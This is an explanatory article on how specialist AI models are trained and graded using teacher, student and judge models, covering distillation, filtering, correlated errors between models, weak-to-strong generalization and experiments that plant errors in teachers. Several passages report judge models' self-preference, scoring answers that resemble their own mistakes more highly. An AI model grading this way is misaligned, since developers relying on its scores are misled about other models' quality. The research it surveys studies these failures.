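# Training and grading specialist AI models when almost all the supervision comes from other models

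## How specialist models are trained and graded without specialists

A specialist AI model is a language model, or a model that handles both images and text, that its developers have adapted to one technical field, such as medicine, chemistry or satellite image analysis. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means taking a model that already handles ordinary language and training it further on a smaller set of examples from the field, such as ten thousand clinical questions with answers. A person or another model has to write those examples and later grade the fine-tuned model. In the first years of chat models, only people could do either job well enough. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, this changed with GPT-4-class models, which wrote and rated answers far more reliably than earlier models.

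Specialists, the people qualified in a given field, are few and expensive. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour to attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate and five minutes per example, a hundred thousand examples would take more than 8,000 hours and cost about $3.3 million. A general-purpose model can write as many in days. In *AQuilt*, Ke, Deng and colleagues (2025) spent an average of about $14 per task to have the commercial model DeepSeek-V3 write 20,000 examples from field documents and to train a small model on them. Models are also less expensive for grading. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference judgement at $1 to more than $10, and that of a model's at less than a cent. Medicine also uses models because real clinical conversations are scarce and privacy rules restrict their use. *Clinical Communication Processing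 with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes relieving this bottleneck as the main purpose of model-written text.

A teacher model writes the training material, and a student model trains on it. Distillation means training the student to imitate the teacher, usually from the teacher's text alone. If developers can also see the probabilities the teacher gave each possible next word, the student can learn from those too, for example that the teacher gave "safe" a 70% chance and "unsafe" 20%. A judge model scores, compares or filters what other models write, for instance by picking the better of two replies to a patient.

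### One question through the pipeline

An invented medical question about metformin shows where mistakes get in. The drug lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, and doctors check the kidneys before prescribing it. The original US warning, from 1994, cautioned against metformin in men whose blood creatinine, a waste product, was 1.5 mg/dL or higher, and in women at 1.4 or higher, according to *Metformin and Chronic Kidney Disease (CKD)* from NIDDK, the US government's institute for diabetes and kidney disease. In April 2016 the US drug regulator ordered new labels based on estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a more accurate measure of kidney function (FDA, 2016). Under these labels, patients with an eGFR below 30 mL/min/1.73 m² should not take metformin, and those between 30 and 45 should not start it, according to The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin.

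A 60-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes has a creatinine of 1.5 and an eGFR of 53. His kidney function rules out metformin under the 1994 warning but not under the current one. A strong model today may well get this right, but the case represents the many less famous revisions.

The pipeline begins with source material, which may be guidelines, textbooks, existing labelled data, or only what the teacher model learned in its own training. A non-specialist can tell from the date that a 2012 guideline may be outdated, but without a source there is nothing to check the teacher's text against. A model may also fail to apply a current source fully. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated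 guideline. By a judge model's count, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and worked it fully into its recommendation in 77.9%. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers. Two clinicians who assessed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers also found a wide gap between recognising a revision and applying it.

Next, the teacher writes questions. The most likely fault is an omission. For example, it might write fifty questions about metformin in patients with healthy kidneys and none about patients whose kidney function is near the threshold. Someone who knows which patients come to a clinic has to compare the whole set of questions with those patients, because the gap can't be seen by reading the questions one at a time.

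The next step is to produce the reference answers, which the pipeline will treat as correct. The kind of mistake in them matters more than the number. Suppose the teacher answers the metformin question ten times and once misreads 53 as lying below 45. This is a random error, which varies from sample to sample, and the other nine answers expose it. If the teacher instead applies the 1994 rule, all ten answers wrongly forbid the drug. This is a systematic error, which the teacher makes whenever that kind of case arises, so asking again only repeats it. Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data makes the same distinction: human data is "high-noise and low-bias", and synthetic data is the reverse. A physician could catch the old rule, and so could another model if it had learned the new one.

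Many pipelines also have the teacher explain its answer, because students learn more from worked reasoning. If asked to justify the old rule, the teacher may write a paragraph about lactic acidosis, a real and dangerous complication of metformin, in which every sentence is true. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this happens in cancer care, where overconfident rationales make outdated advice harder to detect because they back it with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. A hallucination, a stated fact that the source or the world does not support, is easier to detect. If the explanation cites a trial that never took place, anyone with access to a library can find out.

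Filtering is meant to remove earlier errors. One common method is rejection sampling, in which developers draw several answers from the teacher and keep only those that match the reference answer. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), a medical pipeline, allows the teacher eight attempts and drops the question if none of them matches. (In the version that Lambert describes, a scoring model picks the best answers, and no reference answer is needed.) Matching against a reference answer works well for errors like the misread 53. But if the reference answer follows the 1994 rule, the filter discards any correct answers and keeps the obsolete ones. If a judge model does the filtering instead, the result depends on whether it has the same blind spot as the teacher, meaning a kind of case in which a model errs and does not notice the error when it checks. The filter does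 not remove shared errors, which are mistakes that both models make or that one makes and the other accepts.

During fine-tuning, nobody looks at individual examples any more. The student trains on a hundred thousand of them, including the metformin one, and after that the only way to find the old rule is to ask the student about a patient like this one.

Scoring is the last stage. For multiple-choice questions, a program compares the student's choice with a key. For free text, a judge model usually works from a rubric, a list of criteria that is often specific to one question. In this example, the rubric might give two points for relying on eGFR and one for advising a yearly kidney check. A model often writes the rubric too. Lambert reprints a prompt that gives a model a science question with its reference answer and asks for 7 to 20 criteria. If the reference answer is the obsolete one,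 the model may write the criterion "states that metformin is contraindicated". A student would then score higher for repeating the teacher's mistake than for giving the right answer. Judge models also tend to favour their own outputs, which researchers call self-preference.

Model grading still has some value. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports a judge whose verdicts on answers to surgical patients' questions came close to physicians', but warns that errors may be correlated when one AI system evaluates another. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* notes that expert review remains the reference standard but does not scale. Large medical benchmarks such as MedHELM therefore already rank models by judge scores.

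The percentage of cases on which two graders agree can overstate how closely they agree, because if both give one verdict much more often than the other, they will agree on most cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Zeng and colleagues had two judge models decide whether each of 1,709 answers recognised the change in guidance. The judges agreed on 94.5% of the answers, but both said yes to the great majority, so they would have agreed on roughly 87% by chance. Kappa was therefore only 0.566, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the judges are right, since two judges that both apply the 1994 rule to metformin would agree perfectly.

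### Three working designs

Pipelines differ greatly in how much information they give the teacher. *DS²-INSTRUCT* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026) starts from a description of the task and uses no human supervision. The teacher, a general model, lists fifty keywords, expands the list to cover more basic and more advanced topics, adds terms from retrieved public documents, and turns the keywords into questions. It then answers each question five times. The pipeline keeps a question if at least three answers agree, and uses the majority answer as the reference answer.

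AQuilt, a system by Ke and colleagues, starts from unlabelled documents in the specialist field, such as textbooks or legal texts. A small model writes a question, the reasoning and an answer, then scores the result from 1 to 5. By default, the pipeline discards anything that scores 2 or lower. DeepSeek-V3 supplied most of the examples from which the small model learned to write, as well as the scores from which it learned to grade.

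*Earth-OneVision* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the teacher model much more tightly. Most of its 34 million question-answer pairs about satellite and aerial images are existing labels in a new format. GPT-4o writes richer text for some of the pairs, but it may only elaborate on existing labels, coordinates or short descriptions, and may not add new categories or positions. A rule-based filter and then a second model, InternVL3-72B, check the text against the original labels.

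All three teams report better students. With DS²-Instruct data, a Llama model's average over seven tests rose from 14.3% to 42.8%. But before training, it had scored 12.5% on four-option science questions, half of what guessing yields, so a good part of the rise probably came from learning to answer in the required form. Qwen2.5-7B started higher, and its average rose from 48.9% to 55.0%, but its score on the same science questions barely changed. Xu and colleagues justify their filter by arguing that a model is unlikely to give the same wrong answer repeatedly. This holds only for random errors, and they list among their limitations that gaps in the generator's knowledge can pass into the data. In a small human check, one author labelled 500 question-answer pairs and found 94.9% of the medical answers valid.

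The effect of AQuilt's self-inspection can be measured more directly, because Ke and colleagues also trained students without it. Across three tasks, students averaged 46.2 with the inspection and 45.1 without it. Students trained only on examples that the inspection had marked as poor averaged 44.1, compared with about 30 for the same model without this training. Either the inspection hardly separates good examples from bad ones, or the tests are not sensitive enough to show much benefit from training on better examples.

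Earth-OneVision's ban on new categories blocks one obvious kind of fabrication. If the labels record two ships and GPT-4o describes three, the reviewing model can check the text against the labels and find the mismatch. It has much less evidence for checking details that the labels don't cover. If a label is wrong, both GPT-4o and the reviewer start from the same error.

### What a specialist can supply

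Specialists can spend their time on these pipelines in different ways, with different results. One way is to supply content, such as answers, corrections and worked cases. A kidney specialist who rewrites the metformin answer corrects one example, and the next example takes just as much time.

Criteria, the rules about what a good question or answer must contain, have a wider effect because they go into the teacher's instructions or the judge's rubric. The rule "Go by eGFR, not creatinine" takes a minute to write and affects every metformin question in the set, to the extent that the models follow it. The results of Zeng and colleagues are a reason not to assume they will.

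The specialist can also spend the hour checking a random sample to estimate how often the rest is wrong. This corrects nothing outside the sample, and two hundred checked items may not include metformin. But this is the only use of the hour that yields an error rate, and many projects don't have one. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* found that the biomedical studies it covered, published between 2020 and early 2025, audited their data for hallucinations inconsistently. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used all of these kinds of help for a corpus of about 534,000 examples: human-labelled exam questions, instructions for the teacher model that four clinicians helped rewrite, and one clinician's check of 60 items.

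Whether such a ratio is sensible depends on which of the teacher's mistakes and gaps the student picks up, and which of them the filters and judges stop. It also depends on how much specialist work each purpose requires. Choosing the better of two student models should take less than confirming that either one gives sound advice to a patient with an eGFR of 53.

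## Why one model often misses another's mistakes

Suppose two teacher models each label 10,000 patient cases, a hundred for each of a hundred diseases, and each gets 10% of the labels wrong. The first makes random errors, so it mislabels roughly ten of the hundred cases of every disease. The second labels ninety diseases perfectly and gets the other ten wrong every time, for example by always labelling one rare anaemia as iron deficiency. Someone who checked only accuracy would rate the two teachers equally.

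A student that trains on the first set sees about ninety correct labels and ten wrong ones for every disease. Training pushes it towards the most frequent label, which is the right one. Even with only eleven randomly drawn examples of a disease, wrong labels would outnumber right ones only about 3 times in 10,000. The second student sees a hundred cases of the rare anaemia, all with the wrong name. A larger training set would contain more cases with the same wrong name, so the student's error rate stays at 10%.

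Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran a very similar comparison on science questions in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of a GPT-4-family model. The teacher could use only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the teacher. When the researchers instead flipped correct answers at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the teacher's, students became much more accurate than their labels. When they added random flips to one teacher's labels, students averaged away the flips but kept the teacher's mistakes, so they ended up about as accurate as that teacher.

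Whole language models also learn some kinds of error more readily than others. When Burns and colleagues mislabelled the longest questions in a dataset, student models learned that pattern much faster than they learned the mistakes of a real, weaker model. The 1994 metformin rule may be about as easy to learn as the question-length pattern, since it consists of one measurement and a threshold for each sex.

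### When a student outdoes its teacher

Students do sometimes correct systematic errors. Burns and colleagues had small models label data for larger ones, as a stand-in for people one day supervising models more capable than themselves. A GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level teacher closed a substantial part of the performance gap between them, although it was trained only to match the teacher's labels. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalization.

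The same experiments also found a good deal of copying. Students often agreed with their teacher more than the teacher was right, which is only possible if they repeat some of its mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer of them. On language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap between teacher and ideal student than training to the end did, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) derives a similar pattern mathematically for a small neural network. When data is plentiful, the student first corrects the teacher's labels, but further training can undo some of the benefit.

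Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out conditions under which such correction happens. Older theory treated wrong labels as noise. In their setting the teacher gives the same case the same label every time, so some cases simply have the wrong one. For the student to put these right, the wrongly labelled cases need many correctly labelled neighbours, meaning cases so similar that the student tends to treat them alike, such as paraphrases of one text. The student must also be unable to fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. Leaving out a term for students that treat neighbours inconsistently, their bound for one class of cases is:

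student's error rate ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the teacher's error rate, d is how often the student disagrees with the teacher, and c measures how closely the correctly labelled cases connect to the wrongly labelled ones. If c is 0, the bound is d + α, which does not guarantee that the student improves on the teacher. If α is 10%, d is 5% and c is 0.8, the student is wrong on at most 3% of cases.

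Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. It mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered and 33% of the positive ones. The student, a simple classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model, mislabelled at most 4% of those negative reviews in five training runs. In its worst run on the positive ones, it mislabelled 35%, slightly more than the teacher. The measured c was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, so the theory predicted which group would improve.

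Neither condition seems likely to hold for the metformin question. A man with a creatinine of 1.5 resembles men with 1.6 or 1.7, and a teacher that follows the old rule mislabels every one of them whose eGFR is still adequate. Most of the nearest correct labels belong to patients on the other side of the threshold. A student can also learn the threshold without losing accuracy elsewhere.

Later work generalizes this idea, though mostly for much simpler learners than language models. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a linear student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 under one group and 6 under the other, depending only on whether it can represent the largest errors. *What Makes a Strong Model?*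 (2026), another analysis of linear learners, finds that a student suppresses noise in what the teacher has barely learned but closely copies what the teacher has learned well. A structural gap in the teacher limits how good the student can become. In the most favourable result, from Oliveira and Paquette (2026) in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error quarters the student's. Under some conditions in the same model, however, the student doesn't improve at all.

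Most of these theories assume that the student has some advantage over the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual ones: more capacity, stronger or different regularisation (a penalty that discourages complicated solutions), or stopping training early. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, add broader pre-training, from which a student can learn things that the teacher can't capture. Developers of specialist models usually use a large general teacher to train a small student. They can still stop early or regularise, but they can't rely on the student having more capacity or broader pre-training than the teacher.

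How much a student model gains from a teacher depends heavily on what the student already knows. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained twelve teacher-student pairs on fifteen language tasks and found that students gained more when their mistakes had differed from the teacher's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy). Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had reached a related theoretical result, that the gain scales with the student's disagreement with its teacher. Goel and colleagues also tested students on questions that the teacher got wrong but that the student could answer when trained on correct labels. Students trained on the teacher's labels instead still answered 71.9% of these correctly.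 A student that saw the 2016 metformin labels in pre-training might therefore retain them after training on the teacher's examples, while a student that never learned them would have only those examples to learn from.

### What a filter leaves behind

Developers usually try to remove errors before training. Suppose a teacher model writes 1,000 items, 100 of them wrong, and a judge model rejects half of the wrong ones and 5% of the good ones. That leaves 50 wrong items and 855 good ones, so the error rate falls from 10% to 50/905, or about 5.5%.

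The general formula follows from the same counting. Let e be the teacher's error rate, r the share of errors the judge catches, and f the share of good items it rejects. Wrong items that get through make up e(1 − r) of the original set, and good items that get through make up (1 − e)(1 − f). The error rate among everything that remains is:

e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Adding judges helps only to the extent that they catch different errors. If any of three judges can reject an item, the result depends on how their verdicts overlap.

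| Filter | Wrong items left | Good items left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One judge | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Three judges that err independently | 12.5 | 772 | 1.6% |
| Three judges that reject identical items | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Three judges that miss the same errors but reject different good items | 50 | 772 | 6.1% |

In the last case, two extra judges leave the developers with fewer examples and a slightly higher error rate than one judge would.

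Under the formula, filtering leaves the error rate at e when r equals f, because the judge then rejects wrong and good items at the same rate. If r is lower than f, filtering raises the error rate. The obsolete metformin reference answer is the extreme case, with r at 0 and f at 100% for the patients it gets wrong.

An average r of 50% can hide a blind spot that the judge shares with the teacher. Half of the teacher's 100 errors might be slips, such as misread numbers, all of which the judge notices, and the other half might come from the shared blind spot. The filtered set then has an error rate of 5.5%, and all of the remaining errors are systematic. The filter has mostly removed errors that the student would have averaged away in training anyway. To find out which kind of error a judge catches, developers need items in which specialists have already identified the errors.

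### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

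Part of the excess must come from the questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people fall for them too. The models' origins also mattered. A shared developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points on HELM, and a shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, where that information was available. Separately, more accurate models agreed more on their errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two HELM models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of their joint errors. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy raised agreement by only about five points.

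Goel and colleagues, who ran the training experiment described above, built a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) that also accounts for how confident the models are. It uses the formula for Cohen's kappa but redefines observed and chance agreement.

Observed agreement is how often the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer according to its own probabilities. For each question, it is the product of the two models' probabilities for each option, summed over the options. These sums are then averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. If a and b are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1). For two models that both average 80%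 on four-option questions, chance agreement is 65.3%. If their observed agreement is 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

They then sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, overall and within individual subject categories. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

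Nine judge models marked other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without a reference answer, and they also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model under test. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions with an answer key, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% against 41%. Using a different model as judge may therefore not remove self-preference if the two models are similar. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues say that showing a causal effect would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

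Kim and colleagues found a related distortion when they used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it had gotten wrong.

### Juries of judges

A common remedy is to let several judges vote. If judges err independently and each is right more often than not, a majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows. When their errors correlate, a standard formula from survey statistics converts the number of judges, k, into an effective number of independent votes:

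effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The jury was right on 72.0% of items and its best member alone on 71.8%. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

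That study treated the answer chosen by most of a hundred human annotators as correct, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But shared difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the jury's shortfall on this dataset.

Newer judges are more accurate, but their errors don't seem to be more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of replies in which one was known to be better. Their average accuracy was 92%. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three judges together provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation estimate is rough because judges this accurate make few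 errors on 400 pairs, but even the lower end of its confidence interval, 0.42, is about twice the correlation for the much weaker open-weight models in the same study.

Hossain and colleagues also mixed six leading models with five weaker ones. The errors of a leading model and a weak one had almost no correlation (0.07), and the mixed jury was worth 3.8 independent votes. But adding more independent judges only helps if they are accurate enough. The mixed jury's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, while the three leading models alone reached 93.3%.

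Asking one judge repeatedly adds very little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) drew several verdicts from the same model and took the majority. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This example is awkward because independent votes would lower the accuracy of a judge that is right less than half the time on a two-way choice. The paper's comparison across all its same-model juries is more convincing. Predictions that assumed independent votes missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of about 8 to 9 percentage points. Predictions that used the measured correlation, which was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen models on the tricky set, were off by less than one point.

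Correlated votes can also mislead developers choosing between two student models. Treating ten judges' verdicts on one question as ten separate observations makes a small difference look certain. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues simulated, this produced a statistically significant winner when a test that counted each question once did not. Although more questions reduce chance variation, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that they don't help if the judge consistently favours one model's way of answering.

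### Using contradictions to find shared errors

All of these studies needed an answer key. Li and Cai prove that, for the learners they study, even unlimited unlabelled data can't fully replace correct labels. Disagreements between teachers show how their errors differ, but not the part of the error that they all share.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. The method pairs each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true, as with "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and nobody has to know which. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in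 6 of those 10, the method detects those 6 shared errors. It misses the other 4, where the models' answers may be consistent and look like agreement on the truth.

The check gives a minimum, usually a low one, for the share of jointly accepted claims that are false. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. On three of their datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the check's minimum was between 2% and 11%. These figures adjust for the models' tendency to say yes. Two models that both follow the 1994 metformin rule would pass the check, because they would accept that a man with a creatinine of 1.5 and an eGFR of 53 must not take the drug and reject the claim that he may.

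The same study tested the common advice to choose a judge from a different model family. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another type, the correlation was also lower across families, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

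The reason is in the formula for joint errors. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Mixing model families reduces only the second term, which made up about half of the total. The first term depends on how often each model is wrong. In the filtering example, each judge misses half of the teacher's 100 errors. Two independent judges would both miss 25 of them. They would both miss between 31 and 32 at a correlation of 0.26, and 34 at 0.36. If the judges reject good items independently, the error rate after filtering is 3.0% when their misses are also independent, 3.7% at a correlation of 0.26, and 4.0% at 0.36.

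The share of false claims that both models accepted varied far more than this between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Developers would do better to test a second judge on material like their own, measuring its accuracy and how often it makes the same mistakes as the first, than to pick it by brand.

### What general benchmarks can't show about specialist fields

The evidence that models make correlated errors covers many models and several kinds of task, and I know of nothing in it to suggest that specialist fields are an exception.

 

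The benchmark results don't show how large the problem is in any one field. Most of the benchmarks use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions with a fixed key, whereas a specialist training set is largely free text. Its faults include explanations that support a wrong conclusion and questions that the teacher never wrote, and measuring agreement on a fixed set of questions can't detect those omissions. A kidney specialist also can't tell from an average correlation over thousands of questions whether two particular models both missed the 2016 revision.

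On multiple-choice tests, a model's preference for certain answer letters can create or hide shared errors that have nothing to do with the subject. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which might point to missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came mainly from one small model.

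The answer key can also be wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of twelve models on medical questions, found 107 questions that all twelve got wrong. Of the three it reproduces, one refers to a figure missing from the dataset and another has a garbled correct option. In the third, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer was to check the pulse. In all three, the models agreed with one another but not with the key, so any of the statistics above would count each as a shared error. No independent clinician has reviewed the 107 questions, so nobody knows how many are real mistakes by the models.

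If the people or models that wrote the answer key have the same misconception as the judges, the shared error counts as a correct answer. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that methods for estimating judges' shared errors from a reference set then give wrong estimates without any sign of a problem. This is a particular risk in fields where a model drafts the reference answers and a specialist only skims them.

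Models could share more errors in specialist fields than on general benchmarks, because they may have learned a rare topic from the same few documents. They could also share fewer, if models that know little about a topic guess differently. Finding out requires material whose errors are already known, because either specialists found them or researchers inserted them.

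## Experiments that plant errors in the teacher and look for them in the student

Researchers who plant an error in a teacher model know which error to look for in the student and how often the teacher makes it. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most tightly controlled experiment of this kind. Its models had to score eight items, such as products that might match a shopping query, and return the scores as a list. The researchers fine-tuned the teachers on examples in which about a fifth of the lists stopped after the seventh score. These teachers then left out the last score in 19% to 22% of their answers. The students were smaller models from the same four families. Before training, they had made this error at most once in 808 answers, so if a student started making it afterward, the error almost certainly came from its teacher.

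### Learning from the teacher's text or from its grades

A student trained only on its teacher's text gets no practice at continuing text it wrote itself, which it will have to do in use. In on-policy distillation, the student gets this practice by writing the answers, and the teacher grades every token (a word or part of a word) by comparing its own probabilities for the next token with the student's.

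A common measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. If t(x) and s(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token x, then:

forward KL = Σ t(x) log[t(x)/s(x)]

reverse KL = Σ s(x) log[s(x)/t(x)]

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student rarely writes something that the teacher often writes, whether that reflects a skill or a mistake. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it is large when the student often writes something that the teacher would not, and tokens that the student almost never writes barely affect it. Both measures reach zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, mistakes included, so enough training with either should produce the same student, though one can take much longer than the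 other.

Let p be the student's probability of ending the list too early, and q the teacher's. The log-odds of p, or logit p, is log[p/(1 − p)]. Each time training reaches this decision, it changes the student's log-odds by about:

reverse KL: 2η · p(1 − p) · (logit q − logit p)

forward KL: 2η · (q − p)

where η is the learning rate. Suppose p is 0.07% and q is 20%. The difference in log-odds is then large, at 5.9, but multiplying it by p(1 − p) leaves almost nothing. The change is 0.008η under reverse KL and 0.4η under forward KL, about fifty times as much. A decision that the student rarely takes therefore hardly moves under reverse KL, however often the teacher takes it. If the student already made the error 10% of the time, the two changes would be much closer, at 0.15η and 0.2η.

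The table shows each student's error rate after training on its teacher's text, and the rise in its error rate, in percentage points, after 42 steps of on-policy distillation.

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Error rate after training on teacher's text | Rise under forward KL | Rise under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | 19.8% | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | 19.2% | 19.6 | 0 |
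| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0% | 20.5% | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0% | 23.2% | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 22.6% | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | 20.0% | 23.4 | 0 |

Students trained on the teacher's text ended up with roughly the teacher's error rate. They trained somewhat longer and started from a different point, but when Li and colleagues matched both for the Qwen3 pair, the teacher's text still raised the error rate by 10 points.

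The researchers also tested the explanation directly by tripling the strength of the reverse-KL update at the one decision where the error arises and changing nothing else. The student then dropped the last item in 7% of its answers. The formula predicts speed less well. For the Qwen3 student, for example, it implied a rise of 1.7 points, but there was none in the experiment.

A language model can reproduce random errors in its training data, even though the student in the earlier example of the mislabelled diseases averaged them away. The model learns how often each continuation occurs, and its output depends on how developers use those probabilities. The teachers' slips here were random, and complete lists were about four times as common as short ones. A student that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities therefore makes the slip about one time in five, while greedy decoding,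 which always picks the most likely next token, eliminates it.

A greedy test can therefore miss an error that users will see. After forward-KL training, 99.7% of the Qwen3 student's greedy answers were valid, but it dropped the last item in about 13% of its sampled answers. Greedy tests revealed part of the damage in the Llama and Olmo families. With a Qwen3 teacher that made the error 78% of the time, only 16% to 21% of its forward-KL students' greedy answers were valid, because the error had become the most likely continuation.

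### When reverse KL lets errors through

Reverse KL delays such errors but doesn't reliably block them. When Li and colleagues trained eight Qwen3 students five times as long, three made the error about as often as the teacher, and the other five made it at most once in 800 answers.

A student that already makes the error occasionally adopts it much sooner. One Qwen3 student started with an error rate of 0.11%, and 42 steps of training with reverse KL raised it by 11.7 percentage points. For a student that started at 0.05%, the rise was only 1 point. At a rate of 0.11%, a developer would have to sample about 2,700 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. Old metformin guidelines are probably common in pre-training data, so many students may give the 1994 rule at least that much probability before training with the teacher, and reverse KL would do little to stop them from adopting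 it.

A student can also pick up one error from its teacher while training corrects another. Li and colleagues built a student that often ran past the end of the list but never stopped early. Reverse-KL training with the faulty teacher fixed the overrun, but the student began stopping early in 9% of its answers. Training with a teacher that lacked the planted error fixed the overrun just as well, and the student did not start stopping early.

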